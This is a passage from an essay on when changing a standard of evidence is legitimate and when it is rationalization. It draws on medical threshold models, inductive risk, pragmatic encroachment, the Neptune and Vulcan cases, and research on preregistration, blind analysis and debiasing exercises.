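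*Appeal to Consequence, Value Tensions, And Robust Organizations* (2019) accepts this argument but asks what a group should do when truth-seeking conflicts with another general norm. In its dialogue, John keeps bringing up veganism in a discussion group. Jill, who leads the group, agrees that he says nothing false and that he raises the subject only where it is relevant. But members are tired of it, and she fears the group will split. She asks him to raise it less often and warns that treating one value as sacred can make a group's beliefs dysfunctional.

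John objects that anyone could now silence an argument by disliking it. To guard against this, Jill records such conversations for everyone to hear, lets members hold her to the same rules, and lets John argue as much as he likes in a separate room.

Some readers thought this conceded too much. One wrote that a truth-seeking group should need to ration a topic like this only in an emergency, when it has an urgent question to answer. Another said that people in a group with a shared purpose should ask what serves that purpose instead of balancing one member's needs against another's. John might be raising veganism because he thinks everyone's goals depend on it. This reader accepted that people often pursue status and other private aims while claiming to serve the shared one, but expected them to exploit any rule that officially recognized those aims.

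The post's author replied that members have private aims anyway. If they can't admit that they want to be heard, they will argue supposedly about veganism but really about who gets to speak. On this view, a group can't get to the truth by pretending that its members want only the truth.

A third critic asked what would happen if Jill accused a member of putting her own needs first, and the member replied that she had already considered everyone's needs. The author answered that it would depend on the circumstances. The two might talk until each could state the other's view, and if they still disagreed, Jill would decide and her decision would guide later cases. The critic then asked what would happen if people rejected the decision. Weighing values case by case has a weakness here, because the person who does the weighing may have a stake in the result, as Jill does when she has her own reasons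 to want a quiet room.

Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate what a group discusses from what it accepts. Jill doesn't ask anybody to believe that John is wrong, and no group can discuss everything. A group could keep its standards for accepting a claim fixed and still limit what it spends time on. But what a group discusses can affect what it accepts. If members repeatedly postpone the subjects that make them uncomfortable, they will hear less evidence about those subjects, and their beliefs will drift even though their standards haven't changed, so the separate room helps only if people use it.

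### Can someone rationalize a commitment away?

A commitment to follow the evidence is most useful against exceptions that a person recognizes as exceptions. Dana doesn't recognize that she is making one for the sake of $19, because the wet newspapers look like evidence to her. Even if she had promised herself that morning to follow the evidence, she could have kept the $20 bill without feeling that she had broken her promise.

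The promise might even make her trust her own excuses more. One reader of *A Dialogue on Doublethink* wondered whether convincing yourself that you have given up self-deception might be the greatest self-deception, since you would have no way to know. The hiring experiments produced conflicting results on whether feeling objective makes bias worse.

People can also talk themselves out of valuing the commitment to truth. Brienne grew so fond of useful false beliefs that she used self-deception to conclude that accuracy didn't matter much. Someone who still values the commitment can decide that the current case is the rare one with enormous stakes, or that the question is a matter of taste, where evidence is irrelevant. Some commitments do deserve revision, so these excuses can look like legitimate reasons.

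A commitment can be worth having even if the agent sometimes breaks it. Suppose that in the earlier example the agent makes a quarter of the exceptions, sound and unsound alike, because it doesn't recognize them as exceptions. It gains 25 units from 5 sound ones and loses 60 from 20 unsound ones. That leaves it 35 units worse off, compared with 140 without the commitment.

Fewer rationalizations probably get through when the policy is specific. Brienne's rule was to attend to every small feeling of confusion, which is easier to check than a resolution to be rational. A student who has resolved to be honest about her chapter can decide on Thursday night that she has been. If she resolved on Monday to wait for two replies, she has to explain away the fact that neither has come.

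## When is it legitimate to change a standard?

The student would be following a bad rule if she waited for her two friends' replies regardless of what she found out in the meantime. Suppose she finds out on Wednesday that one friend once wrote an essay on her topic. She can't learn from his reply what an outsider would understand, so she should find another reader. If she then learns that only specialists will read the chapter, her success criterion was wrong, and she can reasonably stop requiring that outsiders follow the argument. If her supervisor adds that Friday's draft will go straight to the examiners, a mistake will do more harm than she assumed, so she should ask for more evidence than she planned.

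So people should sometimes change a standard, whether by loosening or tightening it. But a student who only wanted to stop working could give some of the same reasons on Thursday night.

### Treating a disease that is probably absent

A doctor can be right to treat a patient for a dangerous infection even if she thinks he has only a 20 per cent chance of having it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains a well-known medical rule that works like Rigoli's threshold for belief, but compares the benefit of treating an infected patient with the harm of treating an uninfected one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10 per cent, so she should treat this patient. Another patient with the same chance of infection might mind the side effects three times as much. For him the benefit is only three times the harm, so the threshold rises to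 25 per cent and she should leave him untreated.

The doctor may also be able to test first. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should do nothing below the lower one, test between them, and treat without testing above the higher one. Suppose treating an infected patient does 9 units of good, treating an uninfected patient does 1 unit of harm, and a perfectly accurate test exists. Treating the first patient without testing does 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 unit of good on average. Testing him and treating him only if he is infected does 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 units, minus any harm from the test. She should test him if that harm is below 0.8 units.

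None of this changes her opinion that he is probably uninfected. If she wrote in his notes that infection was 60 per cent likely, to make the prescription look better, she could mislead a surgeon who operates only when infection is more than 50 per cent likely. The surgeon chose that threshold to allow for the dangers of operating, and would be applying it to a number the first doctor had raised because of the dangers of not prescribing. On the orthodox view, the stakes can justify changing how likely an infection must be before a doctor acts, but not the doctor's estimate of how likely it is.

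### How sure should a scientist be?

Scientists often accept hypotheses, which is harder to classify as either acting or believing. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't do so without making ethical judgments. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that should depend on how bad a mistake would be. She should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know what probability of avoiding an uncontrolled chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

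Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner's argument bases the threshold for evidence on how morally serious a mistake would be, not on how it would affect the person deciding, so it doesn't justify lowering the threshold just because someone wants to. By this reasoning, Clifford's shipowner should have asked for more evidence than usual, because a mistake would kill his passengers.

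Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory is fairly confident that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A vet might reasonably use the batch on pet monkeys even though a physician wouldn't give it to children. Announcing that the laboratory accepts the hypothesis would endanger the children, while rejecting it would deny the vet a batch they could reasonably use. Always using the strictest standard would be too strict for everyone with less at stake. A proposed law of nature may affect thousands of decisions, and no single threshold can suit them all. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report a probability and leave each user to decide what to do.

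Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis is 95 per cent probable has accepted another hypothesis, that its probability is 95 per cent. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that nobody had a fully satisfactory theory of how to calculate such probabilities, and that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are.

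Jeffrey seems right that a person can be 95 per cent confident of something without first accepting a claim about her own confidence. In practice, though, a scientist calculating a probability has to settle many smaller questions, such as whether to discard a possibly contaminated sample, and the final figure can't reflect every doubt. If officials want a word instead of a number, an adviser whose opinion lies between "likely" and "very likely" also has to round it one way, and it seems reasonable to consider which mistake would do more harm. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

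Jeffrey's division of labour, where it is possible, makes standard shifting easier to catch. A manufacturer who wants to sell the vaccine has to argue openly that a 3 per cent risk is acceptable, and can't hide that judgment in the statement that the vaccine is safe. When the division isn't possible, the next best option is to follow Rudner's advice. He wanted scientists to be precise about which value judgments they were making, because judgments made unconsciously would remain "scientifically out of control".

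### Do stakes affect what it is rational to believe?

Some philosophers reject the orthodox separation of stakes and belief, at least for beliefs that aren't expressed as probabilities. Their view, called pragmatic encroachment, is that practical stakes can affect whether it is rational to believe something. Gao illustrates it with Sarah, whose nephew has a severe peanut allergy. A friend has told Sarah that a sandwich in the fridge contains almond butter, but this friend sometimes makes peanut butter sandwiches, which look the same. If the nephew had no allergy, Sarah could reasonably believe her friend. Since he might die, supporters of the view say that she shouldn't yet believe the sandwich contains almond butter, although her evidence is the same.

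An orthodox philosopher can agree that Sarah shouldn't serve the sandwich, and add that she should be equally confident about its filling in both cases. The two sides may then disagree less than they seem to, because if believing something means treating the question as closed, Sarah can be 95 per cent confident about the filling and still treat the question as open.

They disagree more sharply about a game show that Gao takes from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. Two contestants must say whether a bank will be open tomorrow. A correct answer doubles their money. If they wrongly answer yes, they lose everything, but if they wrongly answer no, they keep what they have. Suppose they have £1,000 and think the bank is 60 per cent likely to be open. Answering yes is worth 0.6 × £2,000 = £1,200 on average. Answering no is worth 0.4 × £2,000 + 0.6 × £1,000 = £1,400, so they should answer no. On Schroeder's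 theory, which treats the bad consequences of error as reasons alongside the evidence, they can also rationally believe that the bank will be closed. He admits this is more controversial than saying someone should withhold belief. The orthodox description seems better, because the contestants can answer no for the money and still think the bank will probably be open.

Gao argues that pragmatic encroachment makes some self-deception rational. In one of her cases, a wealthy businesswoman who is having an affair has good evidence that her husband is having one too. If she believed the evidence, she would sue for divorce, and investigators would look into them both. If he turned out to be faithful, he would be entitled to half her property. She doesn't need to decide quickly, so what she could lose by being wrong could justify withholding belief. But she also resists the belief partly because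 it wounds her pride, as a self-deceiver would.

Sarzano, another philosopher, suggests separating the two by their causes. The woman is deceiving herself if pride keeps her undecided, but she may be rational if the risk to her property does. Gao replies that this test assesses how she formed her attitude and leaves open what she had good reason to think. The test also fails for Suzuki, a jealous husband who has good evidence that his wife is faithful. Like the husband in the earlier example, he is moved by dread of a mistake and not by a wish for comfort. If he wrongly trusted his wife, he might lose her, whereas wrongly suspecting her would only lead him to buy gifts and plan outings.

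Gao assigns illustrative numbers to Suzuki's case. The evidence that his wife is faithful has a weight of 8 and the evidence against has a weight of 1, a difference of 7. The harm of wrongly believing her faithful is 10 and the harm of wrongly believing her unfaithful is 0.5, a difference of 9.5. Because 9.5 is greater than 7, Schroeder's rule would allow Suzuki to believe that she is unfaithful, so either his self-deception is rational or the rule is wrong.

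Gao responds by distinguishing ideal from bounded rationality. An ideal reasoner responds only to what bears on the truth, so Suzuki and the businesswoman both fall short. Real people have limited time and attention, so they have to stop inquiring at some point, and it makes sense for them to stop later when a mistake would be worse. By this more modest standard, Suzuki's and the businesswoman's attitudes can be rational.

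Gao's solution explains well when to keep looking for evidence, but it is less convincing about what to conclude. Suzuki could buy the gifts while thinking that his wife is probably faithful, just as the doctor prescribes for an infection she thinks is probably absent. The businesswoman could think that her husband is probably having an affair and still not sue. They need the stranger belief only if they can't bring themselves to act sensibly without it. Gao's solution also doesn't excuse Tom's reluctance to admit that he drinks too much, insofar as that reluctance comes from shame, because shame isn't a harm that results from being wrong.

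### Rescuing a theory

A failed prediction often gives scientists both a reason to revise their assumptions and a motive to protect a favourite theory. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory implied. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet beyond Uranus. Le Verrier worked out where it should be, and in 1846 an astronomer in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position.

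The philosopher Karl Popper thought this was a proper rescue because the new assumption led to new predictions that could have failed, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. An ad hoc rescue, in his sense, removes the conflict without making any such prediction. His example was Marxists, who had predicted that communist revolutions would come first in the most developed economies, but they came in much less developed ones. Popper (1957) complains in *Science* that Marx's followers "re-interpreted both the theory and the evidence in order to make them agree". For instance, they might blame counter-revolutionaries for capitalism's survival without saying which actions had saved it or what to expect next.

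Blaming an assumption instead of the theory can be reasonable even before anyone tests the replacement. A prediction usually depends on several claims, so its failure shows only that at least one of them is false. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that probability theory constrains how scientists should divide the blame. Suppose an astronomer is 90 per cent confident in Newton's theory and, independently, 60 per cent confident that no planet lies beyond Uranus. The observations rule out both being true and are equally likely under each of the other three combinations. His confidence in Newton should fall to 0.36 / 0.46 = 78 per cent, and his confidence that there is no further planet to 0.06 / 0.46 = 13 per cent, so he should mostly blame the assumption about planets. As with Ann's 90 per cent, this conclusion depends on how he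 arrived at his original figure.

Le Verrier later tried the same solution for Mercury. The planet's closest point to the Sun was shifting by 43 arcseconds a century more than the known planets could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1859 he proposed that another planet, Vulcan, lay inside Mercury's orbit. The idea was reasonable. According to *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), a planet of about three times the Earth's mass, circling the Sun every three days, would have produced the shift, and astronomers now know that such planets are common around other stars. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) reports that people searched for Vulcan for a long time and sometimes believed they had seen it. Vulcan didn't exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

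*Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (2014) notes that philosophers have argued over Neptune and Vulcan since the early twentieth century, because Le Verrier used much the same reasoning to propose each planet. Both proposals were legitimate revisions because each gave astronomers something specific to look for. The Vulcan proposal would have become an ad hoc rescue if its supporters had answered every failed search by claiming that the planet was harder to see than they had thought.

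Popper wanted people to specify in advance what observation would make them give up a theory. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos objected that many Newtonians couldn't have done so. If Le Verrier had promised to abandon Newton's theory whenever a planet strayed from its predicted path, he would have given it up just before one of its greatest successes. Lakatos preferred to judge a whole research programme, a core theory and the changing assumptions around it. A programme progresses if it predicts surprising new facts and degenerates if its defenders only add explanations "cooked up after the event". Newton's programme progressed, for example, when Halley calculated the return of a comet some seventy years ahead.

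This fits the history better, but Lakatos allows a programme decades to prove itself, so anyone attached to a failing theory can say it will succeed later. He accepts that people may honestly stay with a degenerating programme, provided they keep its record public.

Philosophers have also struggled to define exactly what a proper rescue adds. Popper said that it increases a theory's content. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, reports that the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed that Popper's definitions don't work. For example, astronomers before 1846 assumed that Uranus was the outermost planet. The revised system, which includes Neptune, contradicts this, so it can't contain everything in the old system and more. Worrall still thinks the underlying idea is sound, and adds that some of the new predictions should turn out correct.

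### Marks of a proper revision

A person who wants to know whether she is revising a standard or rationalizing could look for several signs. Each has exceptions.

Someone who changes a standard might ask whether she stated the change before she knew the result. If she did, that is good evidence that the result didn't influence her. Preregistration relies on the same idea. But people often discover a real fault only afterwards, as astronomers did with their list of planets. Someone can also choose a lenient standard early because she can guess the result. A student who suspects that her draft is worth 60 can set a pass mark of 60 before she gets her grade.

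Another sign that the change is legitimate is that she also applies the standard to conclusions she dislikes. This test would expose the double standard Gilovich describes, in which people ask "Can I believe this?" of conclusions they like and "Must I believe this?" of conclusions they dislike. But it doesn't mean that every conclusion needs the same amount of evidence. The doctor is right to treat the first patient even if infection is only just over 10 per cent likely, and to leave him untreated only if she is at least 90 per cent confident that he has no infection.

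Implausible claims, such as the one about ice cream and long life, also need more evidence. Thompson and Radell (2021), in *Acceptance of anomalous research findings*, compare two treatments, one with a 1 per cent chance of working and the other with a 40 per cent chance. If each gets a positive result that is three times as likely when a treatment works as when it doesn't, the first treatment's chance should rise to only 3 per cent and the second's to 67 per cent. People tend to neglect how plausible a claim was before the study. Thompson and Radell had 600 people read a news article about a weight-loss therapy. Among those who read a plain report of positive results, average belief that the therapy worked was 69 per cent for cognitive behavioural therapy and 63 per cent for an invented therapy based on psychic messages. When the article explained why the psychic result was doubtful, average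 belief in that therapy was 49 per cent, still very high for a treatment that relies on telepathy.

An evenly applied standard can be self-serving too. Tom might decide that only his conduct at work shows whether he has a drinking problem, and promise to count bad days there as well as good ones. Since he drinks only in the evening, he knows the evidence will suggest that he doesn't have a problem.

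A more searching question is whether someone with the same evidence and the opposite wish would accept the change. The student dismissed a critic because he had read her chapter on a train, but she would hardly have dismissed his praise for that reason. Treating favourable and unfavourable results differently can be reasonable, though. A sceptic who dismisses a small trial that supports psychic therapy might reasonably accept an equally small trial against it, because the second result agrees with everything else she knows. It is therefore fairer to imagine a different wish but the same evidence. The question is hard to answer honestly because the person changing the standard still has her own wish while she imagines someone with the opposite one, and research on the bias blind spot gives little reason to trust her when she says yes.

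Finally, she could ask whether her reason for the change is independent of the result. The result can still prompt the change. As Worrall points out, astronomers proposed Neptune to solve the problem with Uranus, and there was nothing wrong with that. It matters more whether someone can check the reason without relying on the result it was meant to explain. Astronomers could look for Neptune with a telescope. The student can check whether her department requires outsiders to understand a thesis, though she would weaken this safeguard if she asked one lecturer after another until someone gave her the answer she wanted.

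Even a series of well-founded changes can produce a biased result. Suppose a researcher runs 100 tests, of which 50 should come out positive and 50 negative, and a faulty instrument reverses one in ten of each. She gets 50 positive and 50 negative results, with five errors in each group. She hopes for positives, so she rechecks only the negatives and corrects the five errors. Each correction is right and rests on independent evidence, yet she now reports 55 positives. To notice the problem, she would have to ask why she didn't recheck the positives.

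Someone who can't tell whether a change of standard is proper can report the result by both the old standard and the new one. A student could hand in her chapter as "finished, except that I haven't checked the quotations". Her supervisor would then know what she meant by "finished", whatever her reason for changing the standard.

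## Which safeguards work in practice?

The best-supported safeguard is to set a standard before anyone knows the result, in enough detail to rule out later changes, and to have someone else enforce it. Most of the evidence comes from science, where outsiders can count how often researchers report success and compare published studies with their original plans. A few simple exercises have also reduced bias in individuals, though mostly in small experiments. Intelligence, expertise and resolving to be fair seem to help much less.

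### How flexible analysis produces false successes

Researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. A researcher can get a false success without lowering this evidential threshold. Suppose she measures five unrelated outcomes for a drug that does nothing. Each test has a 95 per cent chance of correctly finding no effect. The chance that all five do so is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, which leaves a 23 per cent chance of at least one false success. If that success is in memory, she may decide that the study was really about memory, which shifts her success criterion.

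In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated thousands of experiments with no real effect and counted how often a researcher could still get a significant result by making some choices after seeing the data.

| Choice left open | False successes |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group after a first look | 7.7% |
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
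| Whether and how to take account of gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All four of these | 60.7% |

A significant result that is this easy to get is weak evidence. Suppose a hypothesis starts out 50 per cent likely, and a study with one fixed test would detect a real effect 80 per cent of the time. A significant result should raise the probability of the hypothesis to 94 per cent. With all four choices open, it should raise it to 62 per cent at most, even if the researcher would always detect a real effect.

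To show that this could happen with real people, Simmons and colleagues played 20 students either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then asked for their dates of birth. After adjusting for their fathers' ages, the researchers found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference. They reached this absurd result by using the same kinds of freedom.

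Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn don't think researchers need bad intentions to choose the analysis that gives a significant result. In about 30 articles that measured reaction times, they found that researchers had discarded responses as "too fast" at cut-offs from 100 to 300 milliseconds. A researcher can defend any of these cut-offs, so one who hopes for a significant result can sincerely prefer the cut-off that produces it. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) write that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance, and that everyone knew this was wrong, but only "the way it is wrong to jaywalk".

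### When a researcher runs only one test

A researcher can have the same problem even if she runs only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a researcher who expects Democrats to do better on a maths test about health care and Republicans on one about the military. Suppose neither is true. She looks at the data, notices that the pattern she expected is stronger among men, and reasons that men are more ideological, so she tests only the men. If the pattern had been stronger among women, she would have reasoned that women are more sensitive to context and tested only them.

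If a researcher runs only one test but always picks whichever of two groups shows the stronger pattern, her chance of a false success is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent, the same as if she had run both tests and reported the better one. She can truthfully say that she didn't try different analyses, because she would have made the other choice only if the data had been different.

Gelman and Loken think this is what usually happens, and they regret having called it "fishing", which suggests that researchers knowingly try one comparison after another. One of their examples is the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported in 2011 that students could sense where an erotic picture was about to appear on a screen. Bem told critics that he had chosen this hypothesis before the experiment. Gelman and Loken accept that, but point out that his theory was vague enough to fit many other results equally well.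 If students had done worse than chance with erotic pictures, for example, he could have said that arousal had interfered with their powers.

### Naming a trial's outcome in advance

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data, usually on a public website. Medical researchers adopted it before psychologists did. A 1997 US law created a registry for clinical trials, in which researchers must name their primary outcome, the main thing they expect a treatment to improve.

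*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, and the treatment significantly improved the primary outcome in 17 of them (57 per cent). All 25 later trials were registered, and the treatment significantly improved the primary outcome in only two (8 per cent).

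In 12 of the 25 registered trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other measure of cardiovascular health. If they had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half the trials might have counted as successes, not far below the earlier 57 per cent.

However, because researchers registered every later trial and no earlier one, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall in positive results. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later treatments had been tested against stronger alternatives, but about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. Industry involvement was common in the later trials and should have made positive results more likely. They give more weight to the possibility that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less to add. The institute had also become more involved in designing trials.

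Deaths provide a partial check because researchers can't easily redefine them. If registration had only stopped people choosing among outcomes, the results for deaths should have stayed about the same. Five of the earlier trials found that the treatment significantly reduced deaths, and at most one of the later trials did. But chance could explain that difference, and several early trials were too small to detect an effect on deaths, so the check is inconclusive. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show registration caused the fall.

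### Accepting a study before its results exist

Some journals now offer a stricter format called a Registered Report. Before anyone knows the results, reviewers assess the question and the method, and the journal commits to publishing the study. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology and 152 ordinary articles. The results supported it in 44 per cent of the Registered Reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary articles.

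Correct hypotheses alone can't explain a success rate of 96 per cent. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers commonly plan for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, so about a fifth of their studies would miss it even if all their hypotheses were true. If half of the hypotheses were true, about 43 per cent of studies would succeed, including a few false positives. This is close to the success rate for Registered Reports.

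But ordinary articles could reach a 96 per cent success rate without anyone loosening a standard. Suppose researchers honestly ran 100 studies and 43 succeeded. If journals published all 43 successes and only two of the failures, 96 per cent of the published studies would be successes. Registered Reports prevent both this selection and flexible analysis, so comparing them with ordinary articles can't show how much each contributes. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, such as findings they suspect won't replicate. Scheel and colleagues consider several explanations and think it plausible that less selective publication, fewer false positives, or both played a part.

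Reviewers' standards can also shift depending on whether they like a study's results. In a Registered Report, they first assess the study before there are any results. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes a 1977 experiment in which Michael Mahoney sent experts versions of a manuscript with identical methods but different results, some supporting the experts' approach and others challenging it. The experts rated the methods more highly when the results supported their approach. The manuscript also contained an unintended mistake, which reviewers were more likely to spot if they disliked the results.

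Parapsychologists tried an early form of Registered Reports long before mainstream psychologists did. According to *Study preregistration*, those reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles in the field.

### Do researchers keep to their plans?

Ordinary preregistration comes without a promise to publish, so it is a better test of whether a plan alone restrains researchers, but the results are less encouraging. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered and found no clear difference in how often results were significant or how large the effects were. The preregistered studies had larger samples, averaging about 960 people compared with 537, so researchers who preregister may plan more carefully in other ways.

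In sports science, Bennett and colleagues found that results fully supported the hypothesis in 46 per cent of preregistered papers and 57 per cent of others, which they call a negligible effect. In economics, *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test results from randomized trials in 15 leading journals. It found that preregistration by itself made no meaningful difference, but that there were significantly fewer signs of flexible analysis when researchers had also registered a complete plan for analysing the data. None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to preregister, so more careful researchers may simply have written more complete plans.

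The results are weak partly because researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science*. In two, the researchers followed their plan fully, and in one they disclosed every departure. In the other 24, they left at least one departure undisclosed, including changes to the statistical analysis in 13 studies and to the rules for excluding participants in 12.

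Later checks give a similar picture.

- van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, examined 300 studies and found that many plans lacked important details and that undisclosed departures were frequent.
- *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* covers 100 preregistered studies that pooled earlier research. All 100 departed from their plans, typically in nine ways, eight of them undisclosed. The typical plan had settled only 13 of 23 key decisions.
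- Bennett and colleagues found that 93 of 134 preregistered sports papers either had no hypothesis in the original plan or reported a different one.
- *Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom Through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative Template* reports undeclared departures in 14 of 19 articles. On the more hopeful side, researchers left themselves less freedom when they used a detailed template, and less still when reviewers had checked the plan.

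These counts don't measure how much bias the departures caused. In one study that Claesen and colleagues checked, the researchers had planned to test 80 children and tested 81 by mistake. Peter Clayson, who found that brain-research papers matched only 60 per cent of what researchers had registered, told The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* that busy researchers probably don't bother to report small changes. Dropped or added hypotheses are more worrying, and the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* describes a check of 459 preregistered studies in which more than half of the articles had them. Someone who tests five hypotheses and reports only the successful one still has a 23 per cent chance of a false success, whatever she registered.

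Researchers can be selective about safeguards. In 2011, Simmons and colleagues proposed six rules for authors, such as listing every measure and reporting the results with and without any excluded participants. Years later, they looked at 23 articles that cited these recommendations, and only four cited them for full disclosure. The articles most often cited the rule that Simmons and colleagues considered the least important, which was to have at least 20 people in each group. Some cited it to justify groups barely larger than 20.

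A preregistered plan lets anyone who compares it with the published article see where the researchers departed from it. It also protects honest researchers. A researcher who excludes participants for failing an attention check can prove that she planned to do so from the start. She can also change the plan for a good reason, as long as she discloses the change.

In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Gelman says that a single preregistered test isn't his preferred solution, and that he has long recommended analysing all the relevant comparisons together. Simmons and colleagues similarly suggest that, for data that already exist, researchers show whether the result holds up under many equally reasonable analyses. Readers can then see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of standard, although the researcher still decides which analyses count as reasonable.

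### Hiding the answer from the analyst

A researcher who makes every decision in advance can't respond to surprises, such as a faulty instrument. With blind analysis, she can look at the data before deciding but can't see which decisions would favour her hypothesis. Physicists had used blind analysis for years before MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended it to other sciences in a 2015 *Nature* article.

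Suppose a treated group scores 52 on average and an untreated group 50. A computer program subtracts a secret number, say 5, from every treated score, so the researcher sees averages of 47 and 50. The program reveals the true scores only after she has decided which faulty records to discard and which analysis to use. The program could instead add random noise or shuffle the labels showing each person's group. Shuffled labels would also have helped the researcher who rechecked only her negative results, because she wouldn't have known which ones were negative.

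Blind analysis can fail if an effect is too large to hide or if a researcher who controls the program looks at the answer early. MacCoun and Perlmutter mainly offered arguments and examples from physics, but Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023) have since run an experiment. They had 120 teams analyse the same data about religion and well-being, assigning 61 to preregister their analysis and 59 to develop it on altered data. The teams with altered data departed from their plans less often and in fewer respects, and spent about as much time on the work. The experiment shows that blind analysis makes plans easier to keep, but not that the teams' conclusions were more accurate.

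### Exercises for one person

Most people make up their minds without a registry or secret number to restrain them. The best-known exercise for individuals is a response to a 1979 experiment that MacCoun describes. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. One study compared different states, and the other compared the same states before and after a change in the law. For half of the students, the researchers swapped which method went with which finding.

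Students tended to think the better method was whichever one had produced the result they welcomed. One supporter of the death penalty praised a study that compared states because the researchers had used "a carefully selected group of states". When the same method gave the opposite result, another supporter complained of "too many flaws in the picking of the states". After reading both studies, students on each side reported holding their original view more strongly.

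In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They asked others to consider at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Considering the opposite reduced the bias much more than trying to be fair. Students may have guessed what the researchers wanted, but the request to be unbiased made that just as obvious and helped less. People who want to be fair probably think they already are, whereas the question about the opposite result gives them something specific to check.

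Asking whether you would rate a study the same way if it had found the opposite can overcorrect for bias. Someone with good reason to think a claim is 90 per cent likely is right to trust a study less because it contradicts the claim. If they rated it as they would have rated a study with the opposite result, they would be ignoring what they already knew.

In a 1997 paper, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff tested a related exercise on people bargaining. Pairs of students played an injured motorcyclist and the driver he was suing for $100,000. They tried to settle, knowing that if they failed, they would pay legal costs and a judge's decision would apply. Each student also privately predicted what the judge would award. Before negotiating, some read about the tendency to see one's own side as stronger, then listed the weaknesses in their own case.

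| | No exercise | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions | about $22,000 | about $5,000 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

This is a large improvement, and it affected what people did as well as what they said. But there were only around 25 pairs in each group, so the true effect could be much smaller. In related experiments by the same researchers, reading about the bias didn't bring the two sides' predictions closer, because people expected it to affect their opponent. Writing an essay in favour of the other side didn't help either. A writer can argue for the other side without changing her opinion of her own case, while listing her case's weaknesses makes her address it directly.

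Timing also matters. In an earlier version, which the three ran with Colin Camerer, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle when students knew their side before reading about the accident, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it afterwards. The researchers had assigned the sides at random, so this is good evidence that having a side affects how people read the facts. Few people can read the facts of a dispute before they have a side in it, but an organization can ask someone with no stake to read them first.

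### Answering to someone else

Having to justify an opinion can make people think more carefully or just make them better at defending it. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and concluded that accountability helps only under specific conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to someone whose view they don't know. It also helps if this person is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and wants to know how they reached their conclusion.

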